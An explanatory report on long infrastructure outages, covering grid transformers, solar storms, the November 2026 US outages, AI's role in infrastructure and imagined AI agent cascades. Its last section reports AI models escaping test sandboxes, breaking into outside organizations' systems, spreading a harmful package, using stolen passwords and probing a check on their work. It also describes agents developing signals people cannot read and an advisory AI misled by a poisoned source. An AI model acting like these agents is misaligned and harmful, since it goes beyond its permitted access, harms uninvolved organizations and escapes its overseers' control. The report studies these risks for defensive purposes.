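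Even so, halving the harvest would not necessarily leave Americans without enough food. A person needs about 2,400 kilocalories a day, which is roughly 0.67 kilograms of maize, or 245 kilograms a year. For 340 million people that comes to about 83 million tonnes. The United States has recently harvested about 380 million tonnes of maize a year, most of it for animal feed, fuel and export. At half the normal yield:

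190 ÷ 83 ≈ 2.3

Half of the US maize crop could supply the whole population's calories more than twice over, if there were enough labour to harvest it and enough transport to move it. A diet of maize alone would cause malnutrition, but the country also grows soybeans and wheat. This is another reason to doubt that only 30 million Americans could survive. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, 2016) reaches an even more hopeful conclusion, that food production without industry could feed everyone on earth several times over.

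### Countries that import their food

Many countries already grow too little food to feed themselves. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) applies the later-year crop losses to trade in the same four crops and estimates that most countries would lose between a quarter and half of their imports. Countries would typically lose 20–30% of their wheat imports, but some in Africa and Europe would lose 40–60%.

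These figures assume that exports fall by the same percentage as harvests. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 70 and exports 30. If its harvest falls by 30% to 70 tonnes, in the model it still exports 21 and keeps 49. A government that fed its own people first would export nothing. Jehn and colleagues expect many countries to ban exports and describe their result as the minimum change. They also leave out the loss of shipping fuel, which could stop trade even where an exporter had grain to sell.

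A nuclear war could make matters worse by sending up enough smoke to block sunlight. In the team's scenario combining such a war with the worldwide loss of industry, many countries lost 70–100% of their imports.

Most of this research comes from people connected with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that promotes preparation for such disasters. Its co-founder David Denkenberger co-wrote all the food studies described here. The researchers' ties to ALLFED give them a reason to study severe scenarios but do not make their calculations wrong, and they have published their trade and supply models for others to check. Power companies, which would have to pay for stronger protection, funded EPRI's more reassuring work.

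### Food stocks against the time to restore transport

Starvation could begin long before a poor harvest if food could not reach the cities. At the 2008 hearing, Graham agreed that an average city had about three days' supply. Suppose people have another week's food at home, making ten days in all. If the ration and the deliveries are both shares of normal consumption, then:

days until the food runs out = days of stock ÷ (ration − deliveries)

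| Deliveries, as a share of normal consumption | Everyone eats normally | Everyone eats 60% of normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | 17 days |
| 20% | 13 days | 25 days |
| 40% | 17 days | 50 days |
| 60% | 25 days | Food does not run out |

With strict rationing, the city has about two and a half weeks to restore deliveries to 60% of normal. Restoring some deliveries early gives it more time. Most healthy adults can survive for several weeks after food runs out, but young children and sick people have less time. A lack of clean water would kill people sooner than hunger.

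Delivering enough grain to feed the United States would take a small share of its heavy lorries. At 0.67 kilograms each per day, 340 million people would need about 228,000 tonnes a day, or 11,400 loads of 20 tonnes. If each round trip took four days, the deliveries would require about 46,000 lorries, less than 2% of the country's roughly three million. The country would also have to find the fuel and drivers, mill the grain and get it from depots to homes. None of this is certain, but a government that could still organize deliveries would have a good chance of preventing mass starvation.

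If the blackout were limited to the United States, other countries could also send food, and they would not need to replace everything Americans normally eat. The forecasts of mass death are much more plausible for a worldwide outage.

### Why transformers limit recovery

Power lines carry electricity at very high voltages to reduce losses over long distances. Large transformers raise the voltage at the power station and lower it near the customers. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes and often need special transport, and factories usually build them to order. Each can cost more than $10 million, so companies keep few spares.

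Weiss and Weiss reported in 2019 that an American-made large power transformer took 12 to 24 months to arrive and an imported one nearly three years. Imports made up about 85% of American purchases. Demand has since grown, and by 2025 American buyers commonly waited two to four years for one.

If a disaster destroyed more transformers than companies had in reserve, the last customers would wait until factories had replaced them:

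recovery time ≈ transformers still missing ÷ replacements per year

Replacing 365 transformers in four to ten years means installing about 37 to 91 a year. Power companies might work faster by taking transformers meant for new projects, moving others from less important sites and accepting foreign donations, as Ukraine has done. They could also restore some power to most places before replacing every unit.

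Fewer of these options would be available if the damage were worldwide. Transformer factories need electricity, steel and parts from other countries, so a global outage could stop production when every country needed more transformers. Repairs would then stall, which is the defining feature of a civilization-scale failure.

### Solar storms

The sun sometimes throws out a cloud of charged gas that disturbs the earth's magnetic field. The changing field drives nearly steady currents through long power lines, much as the E3 part of a nuclear pulse does. Transformers built for alternating current can then overheat. They also absorb more reactive power, which lowers the voltage and can bring down the grid.

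In March 1989 a geomagnetic storm caused seven relays to disconnect equipment almost simultaneously, and Quebec's grid collapsed within 93 seconds. The sudden collapse probably protected Quebec's transformers from overheating, and most customers had power again after nine hours. The same storm destroyed a large transformer at a nuclear plant in New Jersey, where the grid kept running. The table compares Quebec's outage with Venezuela's.

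| | Quebec, 1989 | Venezuela, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 6 million | Most of the country |
| Duration | About 9 hours | Several days, with more blackouts later |
| Services lost | Electricity and services that needed it | Electricity, water, telephones and card payments |
| Deaths | None widely reported | Disputed, with doctors reporting deaths in hospitals |
| What ended it | Engineers reconnected the equipment | Engineers restored transmission from the main hydroelectric dam |

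Researchers disagree about which of these effects would dominate in a larger storm. The engineer John Kappenman estimated that a storm as strong as that of May 1921, which was about ten times as intense as Quebec's, could damage more than 300 American transformers and cut off power to 130 million people. A 2013 report for the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that 20 to 40 million Americans were at risk of outages lasting up to one or two years. NERC, the grid reliability body, expects voltage collapse instead of widespread transformer damage, so it expects a short blackout.

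Both sides have weak points. NERC complained that nobody could check Kappenman's private computer code, while Weiss and Weiss point out that NERC had not tested its own model against past storms. NERC's standard also requires grids to withstand 8 volts per kilometre, but Los Alamos National Laboratory estimates that a storm like that of 1859, the strongest on record, would produce about 13.6, and possibly 16.6.

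One estimate cited by Weiss and Weiss gives such a storm a 12% chance of striking in any decade. Over 30 years this would be:

1 − 0.88³ ≈ 32%

Other researchers have estimated much lower chances. The geomagnetic storm of May 2024, the strongest in two decades, caused no major blackout. But it was weaker than the storms of 1859 and 1921, so it doesn't show whether transformers would survive a storm that strong.

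### Which failures could last a year

The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon could cause a year-long outage if it destroyed many large transformers and the electronics that protect them. Several weapons could do this over a wider area than one. A severe solar storm might also leave some regions without normal power for a year or more. The damage would depend on latitude and local geology, and most small electronics would probably survive.

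Saboteurs or soldiers could attack transformers directly. Weiss and Weiss cite a finding by the US energy regulator that losing nine of 30 critical sites could black out the country from coast to coast. Such a blackout would last a year only if attackers also destroyed the spares or kept striking during repairs. Moersdorf and colleagues include an extreme pandemic as another possible cause, because workers might be too afraid to maintain the grid. The outage could then last as long as they remained afraid, even if the equipment was undamaged.

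A software failure that left the equipment intact would be much less likely to last so long. Graham pointed out that the northeastern blackout of 2003 damaged nothing in the grid, so power soon returned. After a worse failure, engineers might have to reinstall software or operate substations by hand, but they would not have to wait for a factory to build transformers.

Software can also destroy equipment. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, researchers wrecked a large diesel generator by using computer commands to disconnect it from the grid and reconnect it out of step. An attacker could also disable the relays that protect transformers, so that an ordinary fault would burn out the transformers. Doing this across a continent would be harder than setting off an electromagnetic pulse, which strikes all electronics in range. Frankel and colleagues note that attackers have to tailor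 cyber weapons to particular devices.

A software failure could keep the power off for a year without damaging any machines if it also prevented repairs. For example, backup power and communications could run out before engineers could restart the grid by hand. A country with a working grid could make repairs possible again by sending generators and clean copies of the software. That help would be likely to disappear only if the failure disabled grids in most countries at once and kept them disabled for weeks.

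## The November 2026 outages: how much infrastructure AI controls today

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, separate faults in the United States disrupted Microsoft's email service, air traffic communications, Workday's payroll software, bank payments and a network at the National Security Agency (NSA). The largest outage lasted a day. The published explanations describe ordinary software and network faults, and AI had at most an indirect part in one of them, although some commentators blamed it. The damage a faulty AI system could do depends on how much infrastructure such systems already control, and nobody has published a full inventory of that infrastructure.

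### Five outages in six days

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the email outage to a hidden defect in the servers that connect users to their mailboxes. A fix for those servers introduced the defect in July, but it caused no trouble until three conditions coincided on 12 November. Maintenance had reduced the number of servers in use, traffic from the meeting service Teams had moved onto the same servers, and North American usage was at its peak. Without the defect, the servers would have handled all three.

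Nearly 14% of the servers' capacity was missing, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). The remaining servers therefore had to carry more than usual even before the Teams traffic arrived:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.14) ≈ 1.16 times their normal share

When overloaded servers stopped responding, the system automatically sent their traffic to the others, which then failed too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. A similar cascade occurred in 2006, when power lines in northern Germany passed their load to neighbouring lines.

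Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as soon as it came back online, according to Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive quoted in ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026). Rogers had avoided this problem in Canada in 2022 by limiting how fast phones could reconnect. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), the disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, and Microsoft declared it resolved 12 hours later, after clearing delayed email.

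The air traffic failure began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November. A flood of about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds destabilized 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports, as Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide as a precaution. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m., after the FAA's network contractor, L3Harris, blocked a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas. The FAA then switched off the function that caused the flood on more than 60 similar routers, which direct data through a network.

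The people involved still disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper wire to fibre. The router's manufacturer says the device worked as the installer had configured it. Bryan Bedford, who heads the FAA, told Congress that the failure came from a faulty fibre line and the forced installation of a new router, according to Aero Crew News' *FAA Chief Details How Arkansas Router Installation Triggered Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy also blamed inadequate monitoring, according to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*.

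The other three outages did less harm. A problem in Workday's disaster-recovery system left some customers' data inconsistent, and Workday took a whole group of customers offline for maintenance while it investigated. A software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed some transactions on 16 November. U.S. Bank warned that payments involving another bank might be late, though its own systems kept working. The NSA lost an internal network for classified messages during planned maintenance on 17 November, but the agency's most important systems stayed up.

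| Outage | People affected | Duration | Services lost | Deaths | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12–13 November | Millions of users | 23 hours 50 minutes | Email and many office services | None reported | Servers returned and worked through the waiting traffic |
| Air traffic network, 13 November | Passengers on many of that day's 12,462 cancelled flights | About 4 hours 45 minutes | Departures nationwide | None reported | L3Harris blocked two sites |
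| Workday | One group of customers | Not published | Payroll and staff records | None reported | Not published |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Customers and people paying them | Less than a day | Prompt payments | None reported | The bank resolved the software problem |
| NSA, 17 November | Agency staff | Not published | An internal classified network | None reported | Not published |

Officials found no evidence that the outages were linked or that an attacker caused them. The timing supports this. Microsoft's disruption ended more than four hours before the air traffic failure began, and flights had resumed by the time payments slowed at JPMorgan. A cascade would have needed a connection between them, and investigators have not reported one.

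### How often would such a cluster happen by chance?

Independent events bunch together more often than most people expect. If outages happen independently at a steady average rate, the number expected in six days is:

m = outages per year × 6 ÷ 365

The chance of at least five in those six days is then:

1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6 + m⁴/24)

There is no agreed count of American outages of this kind, so the table uses three possible rates. The last column divides the year into separate six-day blocks.

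| Outages per year | Expected in six days | Chance of five or more | How often a block has five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.41 | 0.007% | About once in 240 years |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.16% | About once in ten years |
| 100 | 1.64 | 2.6% | Once or twice a year |

How unusual the November cluster was depends almost entirely on what counts as an outage. If the list includes faults as small as a delayed bank transfer, two outages a week, or about 100 a year, is a plausible rate, and at that rate the cluster was unremarkable. Such clusters are also several times more common if any six consecutive days count, because six-day blocks with fixed start dates can split a cluster between them.

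The two largest failures are harder to dismiss. The ground stop was the longest since the September 2001 attacks. If Microsoft has one day-long outage a year, the chance that it would start within two days of any given ground stop is about 4 in 365, or 1%. But nobody chose Microsoft in advance, and a failure at a large bank, airline or telephone company would have looked just as striking.

News coverage adds to the impression of a pattern. After the ground stop, reporters looked for further failures and covered some that would normally have appeared only in the trade press. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) also lists faults at United Airlines, Apple and Marriott. Including these makes the cluster bigger, but it also means counting the many similar faults during the rest of the year.

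### Was AI partly responsible?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, argued on 17 November that AI was probably involved in the outages. *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting* (Marcus, 2026) gives three ways AI could be making infrastructure less reliable: inexperienced people use it to write programs they do not understand, AI agents with unrestricted internet access can cause harm without regard to the consequences, and attackers can exploit AI, perhaps faster than defenders can. Marcus also cites Homeland Security Secretary Mullin, who said on television that AI might be involved in many of the outages.

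The stated causes of the November outages do not match these dangers well, though the dangers are real and AI agents had already broken into outside systems earlier in the year. No published account of the outages mentions an AI agent. The only confirmed attack in those six days hit Optimizely, a company whose software runs on other firms' websites, and it was separate from the five outages.

AI-written code is harder to rule out as a cause, because companies that describe a bug seldom say who or what wrote the code. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from "AI / agents", but it did not explain what the July fix was for. It also has a commercial reason to protect the reputation of AI agents, because it sells them. Its denial is still better evidence than Marcus offers for this outage, since he does not identify a faulty program that AI wrote.

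On the night of the ground stop, *What could possibly go wrong?* (Marcus, 2026) also quoted a report from three days earlier that the FAA was introducing AI software nationwide to plan flight routes. Despite the suggestive timing, the FAA, L3Harris and the router's manufacturer all describe a fault in the communications network, and none mentions the AI software.

The outages may instead stem from AI used for defence. AI tools have been finding security flaws quickly, so organizations have had to rush to install fixes, or patches. AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and an urgent alert followed in October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's failure on patching after that alert, saying that some systems did "not come back up". Emerson Brooking, a security policy expert quoted by Skinner (2026) in *What a doomsday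 cyberattack could look like*, warned that every attempt to fix a vulnerable system risks knocking out others that depend on the one being fixed.

The dates count against this explanation for the other outages. Microsoft's defect came from a fix in July, three months before the PHP alert. The FAA was replacing old equipment, a project unrelated to the alert. American officials did not issue an urgent warning about Java, another widely used language, until 17 November, after four of the five outages had begun. JPMorgan and Workday have not released enough information to determine whether the explanation applies to their outages.

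Marcus's claim that AI was partly responsible is therefore best supported for the NSA, though through a mechanism he did not list. The patching problem could still grow. If AI finds flaws faster than companies can test the patches, many organizations will install the same barely tested patch in the same week. That would be a common-mode weakness, even if every flaw was real and every patch was made in good faith.

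### What AI does in infrastructure today

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on 3 December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky give the strongest recent warning about AI inside infrastructure itself. They write that AI "is becoming essential" to managing the grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They expect it to replace human workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for anyone to step in. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they are still dealing with.

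The comparison is fair but less alarming than it sounds. Those connections did expose power companies to hackers. But the cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016 caused outages of only a few hours, because staff could still work the switches by hand. The danger from AI likewise depends on what it is allowed to do and whether people can take over. The table sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect equipment.

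| Use | Examples | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Electricity demand, solar output, traffic, equipment faults | Operators prepare for the wrong conditions |
| Advice to operators | Flight routes, fault diagnosis, the order of restoration after a blackout | Harm if a person accepts the advice |
| Closed-loop control | Batteries, pumps, traffic lights, mobile masts | Equipment changes before anyone checks |
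| Writing or changing software | Control programs, network settings, security patches | A fault may stay hidden for months |

Forecasting is probably the most established use. Britain's grid operator uses machine learning to predict solar output, and HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* describes utilities using AI to spot unusual behaviour on the grid and transport systems using it to predict disruption. A wrong prediction can leave too few power stations ready, but operators soon notice when demand or sunshine differs from the forecast. The error is more dangerous if neighbouring operators use the same model, because they may all be short of spare capacity on the same evening.

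Control rooms are increasingly using software that advises staff. The British operator's restoration software is advisory, and the FAA's routing tool seems to be too, since controllers still direct the aircraft. OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn't have to break things* reports that infrastructure companies have recently adopted tools in which several AI agents support a decision.

Human approval offers less protection than it appears to. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), an August survey of research on advanced AI in infrastructure, describes a hypothetical grid company with an AI assistant that reads manuals, incident records and supplier notices. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, and during an emergency the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. The tired operator accepts it because it looks like standard procedure. Other software then reuses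 the same wrong information, which delays discovery of the mistake.

This example is invented, but it shows how an advisory system can end up in control without anyone deciding that it should. If operators accept nearly every recommendation and have only seconds to consider each one, their approval provides little check on the system.

In closed-loop control, software changes equipment settings itself. Most of this control is much older than modern AI. The relays that disconnect power lines and the automatic controls that adjust power stations every few seconds follow fixed rules that engineers can read and test. The Spanish blackout showed that such rules can also cause a collapse.

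AI has a smaller but growing role here. OpenMined lists real-time management of electrical load among current uses. Software also charges and discharges large batteries, adjusts pumps at water and sewage works, and switches off parts of mobile masts at quiet times to save power. There is little public evidence that AI models operate high-voltage lines or open water valves across a city without a person's approval. In December 2025, American, Australian and other government cyber agencies jointly advised companies to keep people responsible for safety when adding AI to industrial equipment, and warned against leaving safety decisions to language models.

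Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", in which an AI system gets only the permissions it needs, works in an isolated part of the network, and needs human approval for important actions. Engineers must also be able to reverse its actions. These measures limit how far a mistake can spread, which matters more for a cascade than how often the AI is wrong.

AI's most important use in infrastructure may be writing and changing software, which is also the hardest use for outsiders to see. Several of the November failures followed changes to a system. Microsoft had installed a fix, the FAA's contractor was installing a router, and the NSA was doing maintenance. Rogers lost its network in 2022 after staff deleted a filter. An AI tool that doesn't control a power station could still cause a blackout by writing a faulty update for the station's software.

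### Why no inventory exists

Nobody can add these uses up and say what share of infrastructure AI controls. American federal agencies publish lists of their own AI systems, but about 80% of the country's infrastructure operators are private companies, according to OpenMined, and no general rule requires them to do the same. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that a 2023 executive order had directed federal agencies to assess the risks of AI in the sectors they oversee. Such assessments describe what could go wrong without listing what each company has installed.

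The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in road traffic, electricity, gas, heating, water or essential digital infrastructure. These systems are listed in national registers instead of the central European database. Even complete registers would omit forecasting tools that are not safety components, as well as AI that helped write ordinary software.

Research surveys don't measure how much infrastructure AI controls either. Thapa and colleagues set out to identify the ways AI changes risk, not to count installations. They also describe "shadow AI", which employees use without approval or records. An engineer who pastes an error message into a public chatbot and follows its suggestion has used AI to run infrastructure, but the employer may never know, so an official survey of companies would undercount such use.

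A useful inventory would need only a few facts about each system: what equipment it can change, how quickly it can do so, which supplier's model it uses, and how long staff could manage without it. The last two matter most in judging whether a cascade could reach civilization scale, because they show which operators could fail together and which could recover by hand.

### AI data centres as a load on the grid

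AI also affects the grid by using electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, when most of them did work other than AI, and could use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. This growth strains supply, but data centres' protection systems pose a more sudden danger.

On 10 July 2024 a piece of protective equipment failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The line's controls tried repeatedly to reconnect it, causing six brief dips in voltage within about 80 seconds. Many data centres had equipment that counts such dips and moves the computers to backup power after several in quick succession. About 1,500 MW of demand left the grid almost at once, according to NERC, the grid reliability body. Staff had to reconnect the data centres by hand over several hours.

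Nobody else lost power. But the sudden loss of demand raised frequency and voltage, and grid operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting the voltage. Spain's grid collapsed in 2025 partly because disconnecting customers raised voltage that was already too high. As in Spain, each site followed its own protective rule, and doing so required no AI.

The eastern American grid is so large that its frequency hardly moved. A smaller grid would have less time. In Texas, with stored energy at the lowest level recorded during the 2021 emergency, losing 1,500 MW of demand would at first raise the frequency by:

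60 × 1.5 ÷ (2 × 254) ≈ 0.18 Hz per second

Generators would respond within seconds by producing less, so this alone would probably not cause a blackout. A loss of demand several times larger might, and single data-centre sites of more than 1,000 MW are now under construction. Training a large AI model can also make a site's demand swing sharply, because thousands of chips may start and stop work together. Grid operators can reduce the risk by requiring data centres to stay connected through short dips and to return gradually, much as they already require of power stations.

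Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, because AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. This matters most during a restart. Spain's restart took longer than a data centre's standard fuel store would last. An operator whose restoration software ran in a distant data centre could therefore lose the software before finishing the restart, or lose the connection to it much sooner. Keeping a copy in the control room, with its own power supply, would largely solve this problem.

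### A few cloud and model providers

The Microsoft outage affected businesses, governments, schools and hospitals at the same time because they all used one company's servers. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, also failed, so organizations that had moved their work to it lost both the assistant and their email.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive more than 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure. In October 2025 an outage of about 15 hours in Amazon's cloud disrupted banks, airlines and many other services. Two copies of a program that updated internet addresses had interfered with each other and deleted an important address. The automated system could not repair the damage, so engineers did it by hand. This was again ordinary automation, but the outage is a small example of how automated systems can undo one another's work.

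Large providers also have advantages. They employ more security and repair staff than a small water company could, and they can fix a flaw for every customer at once. Moving to many small providers would probably cause more outages but fewer very large ones, which are the kind that matter for a civilization-scale failure.

The leading AI models come from only a few companies. If hundreds of utilities used the same model for advice, an update that made it worse at one task could affect all of them on the same day. Buying the model through different suppliers would not help. A utility could protect itself by testing each update before using it and keeping a way to do the task without the model.

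### Gartner's forecast of a national shutdown

In February 2026 the consultancy Gartner predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Gartner meant AI connected to physical equipment, and a shutdown caused by a mistake such as a faulty update, not by an attack. It recommended that operators keep an override that lets authorized staff take back control.

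A misconfigured AI system could plausibly cause an outage. Mistakes during system changes caused the Rogers outage and probably contributed to the ground stop, and an AI system that controls equipment would add new settings to get wrong. As companies give such systems more authority, the chance of a serious error should rise unless testing improves as quickly.

But Gartner published the forecast in a press release, without a model that others could check, and it sells advice on the risks it describes. It is also unclear what would count as a shutdown. The American ground stop halted departures throughout a G20 country for more than four hours. If a misconfigured AI tool had caused it, Gartner could reasonably have said its forecast had come true, although everyone involved was safe and flights resumed the same evening.

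Failures on this scale, such as the Rogers outage and India's 2012 blackout, already happen without AI. Gartner's prediction could therefore come true if AI merely caused the kind of outage that other faults already produce every few years. Investigators would also have to establish that AI was the cause, which may be difficult when companies do not record which settings or code it produced.

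## The imagined agent cascade of July 2028: AI agents acting across sectors

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a November 2025 essay from Schneier on Security, includes a short piece of fiction set in July 2028, in which a minor bug at one internet company leads to blackouts, blocked streets, a stock market crash and hundreds of deaths. The cascade spreads through AI agents that each do what their owners want but together make the outage worse. Real agents have broken into other companies' systems and may have caused small outages, but none is known to have started a cascade across several services. Agents could still make such a cascade more likely by connecting services that used to fail separately.

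### The scenario step by step

The bug strikes a provider that many of the world's biggest internet services use to manage their traffic. Many companies have agents that rent servers from another cloud firm whenever their usual one fails, and these agents all act at once. Agents at the other cloud firms treat the flood of requests as a possible cyberattack, so they lock out new customers and slow service for existing ones.

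Companies with their own servers switch to them. This raises electricity demand, and agents at the power companies impose rolling blackouts. Millions of self-driving cars that depend on the cloud pull over and trap ambulances and fire engines in traffic. Small investors' agents trade on the unusual market movements and amplify them. After days of chaos, a temporary closure of all markets and a huge effort by IT teams restore some order.

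| Step | What must be true | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' agents move work to other clouds | They can rent servers without approval or a spending limit, and many do so within minutes | A cap on rentals, or a random delay before moving |
| Other clouds treat the surge as an attack | Their agents cannot tell customers from attackers, and can lock customers out without asking staff | Verified identities for agents, or a shared notice of the original outage |
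| Power companies cut off customers | Demand rises faster than reserves can respond, and agents can disconnect customers | Reserve power, or an operator's approval |
| Cars block the streets | They cannot drive without the cloud and have nowhere clear to stop | Enough computing power on board to leave the road |
| Investors' agents amplify market swings | Millions of them trade faster than exchanges respond, possibly on the same model | Automatic trading halts |

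Cloud firms might have to turn customers away even if their agents recognized the requests as genuine. Suppose the failed firm carried 30% of all cloud work, and the others could each handle 20% more than usual:

70% × 0.2 = 14%

They would have room for less than half of the displaced work. Refusing new customers would protect existing ones, much as load shedding protects a grid. The agents' worse mistake is to slow service for existing customers, because this spreads the outage to companies that had avoided it.

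The blackouts are the least convincing part. Data centres used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023. Suppose a tenth of their work moved to companies' own servers and used twice as much electricity there, while the abandoned cloud servers saved none. Total demand would rise by:

4.4% × 0.1 × 2 = 0.88%

If data centres' share reached 12%, the top of the official range for 2028, the rise would be 2.4%. Grids handle larger changes every morning, although a few places with many servers might run short of power.

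The traffic jam has a small precedent. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked the road. Waymo attributed this to many cars sending confirmation requests to its remote staff at the same time. Markets are better protected, because exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too far, and a five-second pause helped end the flash crash of 2010.

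A chain of five unlikely steps might seem almost impossible, but that is only true if the steps are independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that companies in every sector will have given their agents wide permissions by 2028. In that case each step has a 90% chance of following from the last, and otherwise a 10% chance. The average is 26% per step, so treating the steps as independent gives:

0.26⁵ ≈ 0.1%

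Allowing for the shared cause gives:

0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 12%

The inputs are invented, but they show that the risk depends heavily on whether different sectors become careless in the same way.

Even if every step happened, the failure would be bounded. It would last for days and kill about as many people as the Texas outage of 2021. For the cascade to continue indefinitely, agents would have to keep undoing the engineers' repairs, or the engineers would have to depend on the failed services to make those repairs. In the essay, staff can still switch the markets off and restart the systems.

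### How agents could weaken the separation between sectors

Many failures stop at the edge of a company or sector because the systems on each side have different operators, equipment and passwords. A shared AI model would remove some of that variety. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, note that a few advanced models dominate while AI spreads into more sectors. If agents at a bank, a hospital and a power company all use the same model, a faulty update could cause a common-mode failure across all three. In the July 2028 scenario, a cloud firm that used a different model might have recognized the surge as genuine and accepted some of the customers.

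A company might give one agent the passwords to its accounts at two cloud firms, a bank and a delivery service. The agent could then carry out a bad instruction on all four accounts within seconds. In the past, an employee at each organization would have had to carry out the instruction, and any of them might have questioned it. Giving the agent a separate, short-lived password for each task would limit the damage.

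Agents can also cause trouble by reacting to one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, from conflict and collusion. Most of the July 2028 cascade is miscoordination, because neither the cloud firms nor the companies trying to rent their servers want the outage to grow.

A company cannot find such problems by testing only its own agents. The essay suggests that AI developers publish tests of how different models behave together, but says they probably won't share the necessary data unless governments encourage or require it. It adds that organizations pay to protect themselves, while governments are responsible for preventing a failure of the whole system. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has also called on policymakers to respond soon to the risks of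 interacting agents.

### A smart grid run by agents

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) gives an example in which agents help run an electricity grid at every level. Agents in homes control heating, batteries and washing machines. Another agent combines many homes into a "virtual power plant" and sells their spare electricity. Agents at the national operator forecast demand and prevent overloads, and others trade power across borders.

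Trouble can start in the electricity market. A forecast prompts some trading agents to buy, which raises the price slightly. Agents that follow trends then buy too, news services report the increase, and more agents respond to the news. If each 1% rise prompts purchases that add a further g%, and g is less than 1, the total is:

total rise = first rise ÷ (1 − g)

A 1% rise becomes 2% when g is 0.5 and 10% when g is 0.9. Agents that sell when prices look too high reduce g and calm the market, but Darius and colleagues warn that manipulative agents could fake the start of a trend and profit from the agents that follow it. Competing agents might also learn to keep prices high without an agreement between their owners.

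The most serious part of the example is how the agents communicate. Agents that learn to work together can develop signals that nobody designed and people cannot read. This can make communication more efficient. Darius and colleagues cite research in which agents on a smart grid cut communication by up to 30–40%, without harming voltage stability, by learning when a message was worth sending. But signals that work in ordinary conditions may fail in unusual ones, and an attacker who learned them could insert false messages. Coordination then breaks down, a local fault spreads, and the blackout lasts longer because engineers cannot work out what went wrong.

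Darius and colleagues reached this conclusion by argument, without building such a grid or simulating the whole chain. They cite experiments on some of its parts, such as a simulation in which the pricing agents of electric-car charging companies learned to collude moderately. None of these experiments shows that the parts would combine to cause a blackout.

The weakest link is between the market and the physical grid, because prices can swing wildly while the lights stay on. They become dangerous if a great deal of equipment responds to the same price at the same moment. Suppose 300,000 home batteries switch from charging at 5 kilowatts to discharging at 5 kilowatts:

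300,000 × 10 kilowatts = 3,000 MW

That equals the largest sudden loss continental Europe's grid must be able to withstand. Requiring each battery to wait a random time of up to a few minutes would remove most of the danger, even if nobody understood the agents' signals.

### What real agents have done so far

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes an independent investigation of the incident, which involved about 1,200 agents. The investigators concluded that the agents were gathering information about a check on their work, one that OpenAI never ran.

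The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. Every run involved a single copy of Claude that did not try to coordinate with other agents.

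In the incident that spread furthest, a model published a harmful software package in a public registry. Software that installs packages automatically helped it spread to fifteen outside systems, which ran it. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords from it to enter the company's database. The attack spread no further. After about an hour, the registry's automated security system removed the package, which cut the attack short.

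The incidents show that agents can cross from one organization to another without anyone intending it and can badly misjudge their situation. Anthropic first concluded that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. After further tests, it found that their reasoning was biased towards explanations that let them continue. When researchers replayed parts of the most serious run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually continued until the evidence was unmistakable. A different model had stopped on its own when it recognized a real target, but it carried on in most replays. Telling an agent about possible harm is therefore a weaker safeguard than taking away its access.

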